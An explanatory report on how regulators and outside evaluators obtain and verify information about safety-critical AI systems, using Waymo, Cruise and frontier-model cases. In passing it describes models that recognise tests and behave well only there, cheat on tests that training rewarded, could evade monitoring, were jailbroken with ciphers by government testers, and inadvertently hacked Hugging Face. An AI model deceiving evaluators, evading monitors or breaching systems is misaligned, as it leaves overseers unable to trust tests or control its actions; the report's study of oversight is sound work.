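# Government access to safety-critical AI systems, and how developers share compliance information with one another

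## Who knows what about a safety-critical AI system

A safety-critical AI system is one whose failure or misuse could kill or injure people or do large-scale damage. Its developer, the company that trains it and decides on its release, knows far more about it than the government that oversees it, the public that relies on it or competing companies. Governments try to narrow that gap by requiring reports, testing systems and investigating accidents. Developers narrow it a little among themselves by telling one another about attacks and sometimes about how well they follow safety rules.

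In an unusually clear case, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found the weaknesses in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not tell the public which algorithms the weaknesses affect, how the researchers found them or exactly when.

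The public had first heard of the matter three days earlier, on 2 December, when US officials warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The officials added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Two days before the warning, Anthropic had published a different, purely theoretical attack on newer encryption standards, which made the warning harder to interpret. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin plunged, cybersecurity shares soared, and even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. Outsiders could not settle the question by testing the models, because they were not on sale. A mathematician might have found the same weaknesses independently, but would still not have known that an AI system had found them first.

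### Two kinds of system, and why outsiders struggle to inspect them

Automated vehicles are one kind of safety-critical AI system. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs cars with nobody at the wheel, and a wrong decision beside a school bus could kill a child. The other kind is the frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, such as the latest versions of Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. It has no single use, so nobody can list in advance all the places where it might do harm. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model as one that *could* have abilities that pose severe risks to public safety. The definition uses "could" because many precautions have to start before anyone knows whether the model has those abilities.

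Older technologies are easier to inspect than AI systems. An engineer can calculate from a bridge's drawings what load it will bear, and an inspector can check the steel against those drawings. Drugs are a closer comparison, since chemists often cannot deduce from a molecule what it will do in the body, and regulators rely on trials instead. But the molecule sold in pharmacies is the same one that was tested, which may not be true of an AI system.

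AI developers write the program that trains a system, and the training sets the weights, the numbers (billions of them in a frontier model) that determine how the system responds to an input. An inspector therefore cannot look up the rule for a learned behaviour in the code. Someone who has the weights can run the system, observe it and study its internal workings to some extent, but nobody can yet use the weights to produce a complete list of what the system can do. Most knowledge comes from trying inputs, but there are too many to try them all, and the developer can change the product overnight.

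### What the developer knows at each stage

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, has a better-documented history than most models. During training, the first stage for any model, the developer sees the data, the computing power and how abilities grow from one saved copy of the model (a "snapshot") to the next. Outsiders usually do not know that the training is taking place. Anthropic later wrote in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards, that early signs in training had pointed to very strong abilities. Anthropic disclosed little about the training data beyond the broad kinds of source: public web pages, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models.

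The next step is evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A safeguard is a measure that prevents harmful use, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or adding a filter that blocks them. Anthropic's testers could compare several snapshots of a model and use a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. Ordinary customers never get that version, so when a released model does not explain how to attack a computer network, they cannot easily tell whether it is unable to or a safeguard prevented the answer.

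The developer's own knowledge is also incomplete. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview scored so high on many of the company's most objective tests that they no longer measured much, so it relied on noisy trends and staff impressions. Late in the process, it also found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities. Someone who reads in the system card that catastrophic risk "remains low" faces the same uncertainty, with much less evidence for judging it.

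Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, often starts well before release. Anthropic gave staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, after holding its first 24-hour review before internal deployment because it was worried about damage to its own systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports, based on Anthropic's own documents, that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after that, in monitored internal use. The public learned of the model by accident on 26 March, thirty days after staff got access. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the company had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store, among close to 3,000 unpublished files. The draft described unprecedented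 cybersecurity risks. Some customers were already trying the model by then.

At release, the developer decides who gets access to the model and who gets information about it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, and that eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others would use it to find and repair them. Anthropic published the system card but did not release the model to anyone else.

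Developers usually tie decisions of this kind to a safety framework, a published policy on which risks the developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. In September 2026, for instance, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI had announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would at first have access to its strongest cybersecurity abilities. Outsiders can read what the thresholds are, but the developer normally judges whether a model has reached one. The framework also does not always explain the decision. Anthropic stated that its own framework had not required it to hold Mythos Preview back from general release, so outsiders could not have predicted that decision from the policy alone.

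Developers update AI systems after release and also correct what they have published about them. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two later configurations of one model, Anthropic (2026) logged a change on 25 June because it had rated the risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as "low" in the summary but "very low" in the body. It also admitted misdescribing how it ran one of its tests. Readers know about these errors because Anthropic listed them, but a developer can adjust a filter without changing the product's name or leaving any trace that a user could find.

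### Disclosure, access and verification

"Transparency" can mean any of three things, and Waymo's trouble with school buses shows the differences. On 22 September 2025, one of its cars in Atlanta drove around a bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, close to children who were getting off. Media reports prompted the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to open an inquiry in October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The regulator knew of one incident but inferred that earlier ones were likely because the cars covered roughly two million miles each week.

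Disclosure means the developer tells someone something, and the recipient must decide whether to believe it. For example, Waymo told NHTSA that it had installed a software fix on every affected car by 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

Access means that an outsider examines the system, its records or its makers directly. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, lists what an evaluator may need to see: at least documentation, data, code and models, and often how the company makes its decisions. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigator, shows why such inside detail matters. It describes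 an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, and Waymo is a party to the investigation. The car stopped for the bus, then sent a query to a human assistant in Michigan asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A street camera could have filmed the car passing but not the question or the wrong answer, and a repair to the car's software might do nothing about the human mistake.

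Verification means checking that a disclosed claim is true without relying on the developer's word. Austin's school buses carry their own cameras, and the school district reported incidents itself. The January incident came eight weeks after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new query, covering 2,895 vehicles according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified in its earlier inquiry happened after the fix. Waymo's statement that it had installed the software may be accurate, but the later incidents put in doubt whether the cars now stop for school buses. The query is not a finding of fault, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

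Outsiders have few independent records of what frontier models do, though some claims about the models are easy to check. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Mythos Preview, one on a proposed digital signature scheme called HAWK and one on a reduced version of the common cipher AES. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that the HAWK attack finishes within hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code to see whether it recovers keys. The AES result is harder to check, because even with the help of a machine-checked proof, human experts may still have to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

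Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid but declined to name the algorithms. His agency had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. His statement carries some weight because he has less reason than the companies to exaggerate what their models can do. But his listeners in December had nothing to run, so they could not check this disclosure either.

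### Four audiences

How much a developer can safely disclose depends on who receives the information. The public includes customers, journalists and independent researchers, but also attackers, which is why a developer would withhold a method of breaking encryption. Governments can keep secrets and can often compel answers, but their agencies want different information. A security agency wants to know about the encryption flaw, while a regulator wants to know whether the company followed the rules, so a developer that has briefed one has not necessarily briefed the other.

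Three government bodies matter most for frontier models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models and is the industry's contact point for testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government, tests frontier models, sometimes before release under voluntary agreements. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act.

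A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside both the developer and the government that tests models or reviews safety claims. METR, a nonprofit research group in California, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own and reviews developers' risk assessments. Such an evaluator has no legal power to demand anything, so it sees only what the developer agrees to show it.

Rival developers understand the material best, but a company also has the most commercial reason to fear sharing it with them. Much of what would interest a rival is a trade secret, meaning information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Rivals sometimes cooperate. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that the two companies ran safety tests on each other's models in the summer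 of 2025, but those models were already public. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, gives developers a standing channel for exchanging safety information under an agreement among its members. A rival can also be a partner. Google and Microsoft build their own AI models and were among the partners that received Mythos Preview.

A regulator can have full access to a report that the public sees only in part. Tesla filed accounts of its automated-driving crashes with NHTSA but marked every narrative as confidential business information, so the narratives were redacted, or removed, from the public versions. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*, no other operator of automated vehicles had redacted its reports completely. Tesla restored all 17 narratives after withholding them from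 the public for most of a year. They showed that the automated system had not been at fault in most of the crashes, though a few were concerning.

### Compliance information and threat information

The December cryptography findings are threat information, which means facts about attacks, flaws and dangerous abilities. They help defenders decide what to replace, but they may not show whether anyone broke a rule. Compliance information is evidence of whether a developer follows a law, its own published commitments or an industry norm.

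Crash reporting shows the difference between information about a danger and information about compliance. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires certain manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla after noticing numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Such a report can still accurately describe a danger on the road, while its date is evidence about whether Tesla met its duty to report on time.

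Some events yield both threat information and compliance information. In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the breach. How the models got in is threat information that other companies could use to protect themselves. A thorough account of the intrusion could still omit compliance information, such as whether OpenAI had followed its own rules for containing models. Developers have a reason to prefer sharing threat information, because warning others about an attack makes them look responsible, whereas evidence about their own conduct may lead to a fine.

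Outsiders often lack the dates they would need to check a developer's compliance. Anthropic's safety framework requires it to cover an internally deployed model in its regular risk reports if the company judges that the model adds significant risk beyond that of its public models. Outsiders could not ask whether this requirement applied to Mythos Preview in February 2026 unless they knew that staff had started using it. In their December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had reported the cryptographic weaknesses to the government "promptly", but they declined to publish the exact timeline of the discoveries, so readers cannot tell how long the government waited to be informed.

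## What information a regulator needs

A regulator needs only the facts that bear on its decisions, and it needs them early enough to affect those decisions. Test results that arrive a week after a model's release cannot help anyone decide whether to delay it, but they may still help an investigator determine what the company knew at the time.

### Decisions and the facts they turn on

Most of what a regulator does with information about a safety-critical AI system comes down to five decisions.

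| Decision | Facts it turns on | When they must arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Set a rule | What systems can do, how they could cause harm, which precautions developers take and whether these work | Before drafting, and again when practice changes |
| Allow or delay a release | Test results for the exact version, its safeguards, how hard testers tried to defeat them, who will get access | Before release, with time to repeat a test |
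| Respond to an incident | What happened from start to finish, whether it could happen again today, which other copies share the fault | Within hours or days, with corrections as facts emerge |
| Enforce a rule | What the company did, what its staff knew and when | Months later if necessary, provided the company has kept its records |
| Plan ahead | Training runs under way, computing power, use of AI for AI research inside the company | Regularly, before products appear |

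A regulator needs to know more to set a specific rule than a broad one. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) contrast broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, with detailed rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous abilities under a set protocol. A regulator has to know that the protocol works before writing the detailed rule. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, partly because they think regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at prescribing them. Starting with principles does not reduce the need for information, because a regulator that has only told companies to be safe has to look at what each of them does and why.

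A model can do harm before its release. Anderljung and colleagues considered a deployment licence, which a developer would get by showing that it met safety standards. They argued that such a licence might come too late, because someone could steal the model first and developers already use models internally. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, so a regulator that examined only releases would have missed that period.

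Enforcement depends on records that the company did not write for the regulator. A company chooses what to include in a summary, but its internal messages and logs can show what its employees knew. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested that regulators may need powers to demand information, visit sites and require audits.

### Early proposals for reporting

Anderljung and colleagues made the general case for "regulatory visibility" in 2023. They argued that regulators who do not understand the technology, or the companies and resources behind it, may regulate the wrong thing, choose remedies that do not work or cause unintended harm. They proposed some mixture of voluntary disclosure, compulsory reports, audits and legal protection for whistleblowers. They also argued that an agency should collect only the information it clearly needs and let few people see it, because sensitive facts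 can leak.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out what developers might report and to whom, dividing the information into three categories. "Development and deployment" covers training methods, data, computing power, current and upcoming training runs, and expected uses. Only governments would receive this information, because it is commercially sensitive. "Risks and harms" covers safety test results, evidence of dangerous abilities, and incidents, including near misses. "Mitigations" covers safeguards and how the company manages risk. Information about risks and mitigations would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed information themselves. An incident report, for instance, would describe the dangerous use but leave out the model's architecture and training data.

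Much of this is threat information. But under mitigations, developers would also report times when they had not adopted their internal safety procedures or the procedures had failed. This is compliance information, which a company has an obvious reason to leave out.

Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. Rivals would see a developer's safeguards but not how it builds a capable product, and a technique for making a model behave as intended belongs to both categories. They also warn that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Their remedies include safe harbours, which would protect a company from legal liability arising from what it reports, and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

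When Kolt and colleagues wrote, the main US requirement was an executive order by President Biden, which initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes what legislators and officials have adopted since. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to have a safety framework that covers internal use and to send the state confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from that use. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to describe how they use their models, including to develop other models. SB 53 and the EU code also call for reports of serious incidents. These duties come closest to what Kolt and colleagues listed under risks and mitigations. But as Charnock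 and colleagues point out, neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what information about internal deployments a developer should disclose.

### Models at work inside the company

Charnock and colleagues try to fill that gap. They define an internally deployed model as one whose tasks shape the developer's AI research, its development of new models or its core infrastructure. A model also sold to the public counts if it does this kind of work. Customers who use the same model cannot observe how much freedom it has inside the company.

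On capabilities, developers would explain how an internal model relates to the public ones, where it is well ahead of them, and how it scores on a few tests relevant to automating AI research. They would also state what share of the computing power used to run models internally goes to this work. These disclosures would give early warning, because a shift of computing power towards internal use can mean that the company is automating its research. If the internal model is a variant of a public one, outsiders can also infer something about its safety training. But rivals might learn of a new model long before its release, or see that a competitor is investing heavily in automated research and speed up their own. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that developers tell regulators about the model's origins first and the public after a short delay, and give computing figures only in summary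 or relative form. Regular testing also costs money, and some tests are becoming too easy to reveal much about the strongest models.

Information about how developers use their own models would help a regulator judge how bad an internal accident could be. A model that drafts code for a human to check can do less damage than one that alters the training of its successor for days without supervision. Developers would report the kinds of task, how long models usually run without a human steering them, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Because these reports could reveal working methods that competitors want to copy, the public version would stay general and the details would go to regulators or trusted third parties. The reports could also reveal that a company supervises its models poorly, which gives a regulator a reason to ask for them. Charnock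 and colleagues count this exposure among the risks of disclosure and concede that confidentiality cannot remove it, since a regulator may still object.

Safeguards are harder to report safely, because a detailed description of a company's monitoring could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, to evade it. But a regulator wants to know how the company monitors its models, how thoroughly its staff have tried to fool the monitoring, and how the models score on tests of misalignment. Outside scrutiny can also find faults in these safeguards. In 2026 David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and discovered several new weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment training, which a company can generally describe without exposing a weakness, from the monitors and filters that catch violations. They would send sensitive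 details of the monitors and filters through secure channels.

Under governance, developers would list forbidden uses, such as letting a model alter its own weights. They would also explain roughly how many staff have access, what those staff may do, how they report incidents and how often the company reviews its rules. A regulator could use this to assess the danger from insiders and to see whether the company has considered it. The drawbacks mostly concern incentives. A company that expects to publish whatever it finds may examine itself less closely, and one with a careless rival may cite the rival as a reason not to improve. Charnock and colleagues suggest that third parties could keep their reviews confidential, which would make companies more willing to cooperate. But confidentiality would also make companies less likely to improve their practices in order to look better than their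 competitors, a benefit the researchers hope for elsewhere.

Since companies will object to some of the list, Charnock and colleagues give priority to four items:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
- broadly, how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones
- what safeguards are in place
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

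Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. If they reported only when they released a model, they might never mention internal research unrelated to that model. The fixed interval also makes reporting depend less on the developer's judgement of which changes are significant.

Outsiders would find it hard to check such a report. Charnock and colleagues accept this, but they think developers have weak incentives to mislead, because the reports leave a written record that regulators can use if a claim turns out false. An automated-vehicle company's dealings with its regulators in 2023 give some reason to doubt that the incentives are so weak.

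### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but ran over her and stopped. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2024), the car did not detect that she was underneath it, so it tried to pull over to the side of the road and dragged her more than 20 feet. Regulators urgently needed to know about the dragging because it was the automated system's mistake, and other Cruise cars might do the same.

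The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the incident for Cruise and General Motors, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator. The firm found that more than 100 employees, including some who briefed officials, knew of the dragging before the meetings with regulators on 3 October. Those giving the briefings planned to play a 45-second video, let the "video speak for itself" and answer any questions. The company's leaders were preoccupied with news stories that wrongly blamed the Cruise car for the first collision.

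When Cruise met NHTSA, the part of the video that showed the dragging did not play, and nobody described it. Cruise sent the agency the complete video the same day. But according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the written report Cruise filed that day did not mention the dragging, although the form asked for details from before, during and after the crash. Cruise also left it out of the ten-day report, and first described it in an update on 3 November. Quinn Emanuel found that the first report was drafted by a paralegal, who said he had not known about the dragging. He also filed the ten-day report, which stated that there was nothing new, and the firm found no evidence that a lawyer read it first.

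The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, wrote in its *Order of Suspension* (2023) that the footage Cruise showed it ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the car's later movement only from another government agency. The law firm Quinn Emanuel disputed this. It judged that Cruise had played the full video or tried to, and that a poor internet connection might have disrupted it. The firm did not interview the regulators, and a forensic review could not determine which video Cruise had shown. On either account, nobody from Cruise told the DMV that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

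The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates driverless taxis, got its first account by telephone. According to a CPUC staff member's declaration (CPUC, 2023), a Cruise employee said the car had immediately stopped and contacted remote assistance. The car had stopped, but it then started moving again.

NHTSA said it discovered the omission when it viewed video it had requested from Cruise (SFist, 2024). It opened an investigation on 16 October. On 24 October the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit because it judged the cars unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then halted driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software (Fortune, 2024).

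The fines took longer than the loss of the permit. In June 2024, Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise would pay the CPUC $112,500, the maximum penalty, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in September and a $500,000 criminal fine in November. The fines totaled about $2.1 million, but losing the permit probably hurt Cruise more.

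Official findings also changed the evidence on whether Cruise had meant to deceive. Quinn Emanuel wrote in January 2024 that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish an intention to mislead. Ten months later, in a deferred prosecution agreement, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record to obstruct or influence the agency's investigation. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement's terms within three years. The agreement avoided a trial, so no court tested the evidence, but a company's admission to prosecutors still carries more weight than an earlier review it commissioned itself.

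An incomplete report of this kind can mislead a regulator more than no report at all. An agency that has received nothing knows it lacks an account of the crash and can ask for one. Cruise's written reports gave what looked like a complete account, in which a human driver caused the accident and the automated car braked. That account drew attention to the human driver and away from a fault that other Cruise cars might share. When Cruise then reported that there was nothing new, officials had another reason not to investigate further. NHTSA could correct the account only because it also had the original recording.

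### Whether regulators can use what they receive

Original records help only if someone has the time and skill to examine them. Kolt and colleagues list weak institutional capacity among the obstacles to their scheme. They want the government bodies that receive reports to have secure systems, technical competence, independence and the authority to act, and they think governments still have to develop this combination. Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and urge governments to build capacity quickly.

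The Cruise video shows how a regulator can miss a vital fact even when it has a complete record. Quinn Emanuel identified the dragging in one of the video's nine panes, which showed different camera views. Several Cruise employees recalled that some officials from the Department of Motor Vehicles did not watch the whole video, in some cases because it shocked them. Those employees had an interest in the matter, but the danger is real. If officials at a meeting about a single crash can miss the most important seconds of a 45-second video, an agency that receives thousands of files will miss more.

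A regulator could ask for fewer and shorter reports. A threshold can limit incident reports to serious events, and Charnock and colleagues favour a similar approach to routine reports. They draw on a proposal that the depth of a report should depend on how much a model's abilities or risks have grown since the last one, so a developer whose risks had barely changed could mostly confirm its previous assessment. Routine reporting would then be manageable, since ten developers reporting every 90 days would send a regulator about 40 reports a year, many of them short. Kolt and colleagues would also divide the work by sending cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies the information in their own fields.

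Fixed formats make omissions easier to notice. After the crash, NHTSA required Cruise to report in set categories every 90 days for two years:

- the number of vehicles, the miles they drove and how they operated, for each postal area
- each important update to the driving software
- known traffic violations, including those for which nobody had issued a citation
- the measures and thresholds by which Cruise judged whether to expand or cut back its operations

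An official can compare reports filed on the same form and see what has changed or gone missing, but the form has to include the right questions. NHTSA's crash form already had a narrative field that called for details from after the crash, and Cruise left them out. A separate question about whether the car had moved again after the collision would have been harder to overlook, and a false answer would have contradicted the video.

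Specific questions on a reporting form cover only the kinds of accident its designers have imagined. Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules can quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. This is a greater problem for frontier models, whose failures are less familiar than car crashes. Their reporting forms need space for developers to describe unexpected failures, and somebody has to read those descriptions. Reporting thresholds, like those in safety frameworks, are weaker if the developer decides whether it has crossed one.

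Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests agencies can use some kinds of information well. NHTSA could spot Tesla's late crash reports because the reports contained dates its staff could compare. By contrast, NHTSA's school bus inquiry into Waymo began only after the media reported an incident.

For frontier models, the best evidence comes from government testers. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to non-public versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. The testers found several ways past them, including requests disguised in ciphers and "universal jailbreaks", which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. Both bodies clearly had staff who could use detailed access. Their success is not evidence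 that California's Office of Emergency Services has the staff it needs, because its officials may have to read quarterly summaries and notice what a company has left out, which is different work from finding ways past a filter.

Third-party evaluators can supply some of the missing expertise. In early 2026, METR assessed the risks from internal deployment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Schuett and colleagues want both regulators and third parties to oversee developers closely. An agency with few specialists could learn a good deal from an assessment like METR's, but it would still need someone who could tell what, if anything, METR had been unable to examine.

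## Levels of access and what each can establish

Outside evaluators can assess a model's safety with different levels of access. From least to most, the usual levels are documents, queries to the finished model, queries with the safeguards removed, reasoning traces and fine-tuning, weights and internals, training records, interviews, and a standing presence in the company. This order is approximate, because an evaluator may interview staff without seeing the weights, or have the weights but know nothing about how the company makes decisions.

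### Documents and queries

Documents let a reader judge whether a developer's argument supports its conclusion. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of a report in which Anthropic rated the risk from its models' misalignment as low. They thought the rating was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment. Examples that appeared only in the internal version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. But a reviewer who has only a report cannot find a test result that the company misrecorded or left out, unless something else in the report contradicts it.

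A tester who can query the finished model gets evidence that does not depend on the developer's account. A single answer can prove that a model is able to explain how to make a nerve agent. Proving that a model will not do something is much harder, because the tester has to generalise from the questions asked to all the questions users might ask.

### What a thousand clean tests can show

Suppose a tester runs a model 1,000 times and it never fails. If the runs are independent and each has the same probability *p* of failure, the chance of 1,000 clean results is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. So if the true failure rate were above 3 in 1,000, the tester would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. This is what statisticians mean by 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in 1,000.

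The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test cannot exclude a rate of 3 in 1,000, which would produce 30,000 failures in ten million uses. As a rule of thumb, the highest rate that testing cannot exclude is 3 divided by the number of tests without a failure. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million such tests.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the tester wrote ten prompts and reworded each 100 times, and the rewording never changed the outcome, the 1,000 results contain no more information than ten. The limit then rises from 0.3% to about 26%. The calculation also assumes that the tests are representative of real use, but attackers do not pick their prompts at random, and they reuse the ones that work.

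A model that recognises tests breaks the second assumption, and more testing does not fix this. Suppose it recognises 900 of the 1,000 tests and behaves well in all of them, whatever it would do for a real user. Only the other 100 tests provide evidence about real use, so the limit is about 3 in 100, or 300,000 failures in ten million uses. A tester who sees only the answers cannot tell which tests to discard. If the model recognises every test, the tester has learned only how it behaves in tests. This is a practical problem. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, an evaluator specialising in models that covertly pursue unintended goals, reports that its joint work with OpenAI has shown that models' awareness of evaluation affects what they do.

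### The case against query-only audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for giving auditors more than "black-box" access, which lets them send queries and read the answers but see nothing of the model's workings. According to the summary in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), auditors can try only a limited number of inputs, and their own ideas about what might go wrong bias which ones they choose. An auditor who tries to explain a model's behaviour from inputs and outputs alone may also get the cause wrong.

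Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to have two further kinds of access. "White-box" access covers the model's weights and internal computations. An auditor can use these to calculate how a small change to a prompt would shift the answer, and so search for harmful prompts systematically. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about the model's development, such as training methods, data and internal test results, which the auditor can use to decide where to look for problems.

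Later work by Hurel and colleagues for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, uses a three-level scale that other researchers proposed in January 2026. At the lowest level, the evaluator can query the model and read basic documentation. At the middle level, the evaluator can also, for example, see the model's raw reasoning, fine-tune the model and read detailed documents about its training and safeguards. Only the top level gives full access to weights, training data and internal findings. The middle level therefore provides much of what Casper and colleagues wanted without requiring the developer to hand over the weights. Hurel and colleagues write only that the top level "probably" gives the most accurate risk assessments.

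The timing of access also matters. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only a model's final snapshot, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final snapshot could have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face intrusion, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on things outside the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it. An auditor with complete white-box access to the finished weights could miss both kinds of problem. Apollo sells evaluations, so it gains if developers accept this argument, but the point about timing follows from the dates.

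### Looking behind the answers

If a model with its safeguards removed still cannot help with an attack, that is decent evidence that it lacks the ability, provided the testers tried hard enough. Poor instructions or missing tools can make a capable model look weak. Testing the unprotected version also doesn't show whether the safeguards on the real product work, so a thorough evaluator needs access to both versions. The EU's code of practice commits developers to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access" in general and unprotected versions "where appropriate", but Hurel and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what counts as sufficient.

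A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working through a problem, before it answers. Developers may show users only a summary of it. The raw trace can show that a model reached a correct answer by cheating, or that it suspected a test, which would let the tester in the example above discard some of the 1,000 results. But a model might suspect a test without writing that down. Apollo is now examining at OpenAI whether reasoning relevant to undermining the company's control would be detectable at all, so a trace with no sign of bad intent is not yet strong evidence that the model has none.

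Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples that the tester chooses. If a little fine-tuning brings out a dangerous ability, the model probably had most of that ability already and the safeguards were hiding it. If it brings out nothing, the tester may have picked the wrong examples. Fine-tuning also imitates what a thief could do with stolen weights. NTIA quotes the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later split off, as saying that auditors need enough resources to simulate this.

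With access to the weights, an evaluator can study the numbers a model computes as it handles a prompt. Researchers can sometimes find a pattern that corresponds to "this looks like a test" even when the trace doesn't mention a test, and they can change the pattern to see whether the behaviour changes too. This supports claims about why a model behaves as it does, which queries alone can rarely do. But the methods are incomplete, and researchers who find no pattern for deception may just not know what it looks like. The weights also contain no information about who uses the model inside the company, or for what.

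### Looking at the company

Training records show what the developer rewarded. A model that cheats on tests may have learned to do so because training rewarded it for passing them. An evaluator with the logs can check whether that happened, when it started and whether anyone noticed. The logs of a large training run are far too long to read in full, so the evaluator has to sample them or search them with other models. The evaluator also may not be able to tell whether a gap in the logs means that nothing happened or that recording was switched off.

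Interviews explain why people made the decisions in the records, and they can lead an evaluator to documents it didn't know to ask for. For its 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. But people can leave out what nobody asks about, as Cruise's staff did when they briefed officials.

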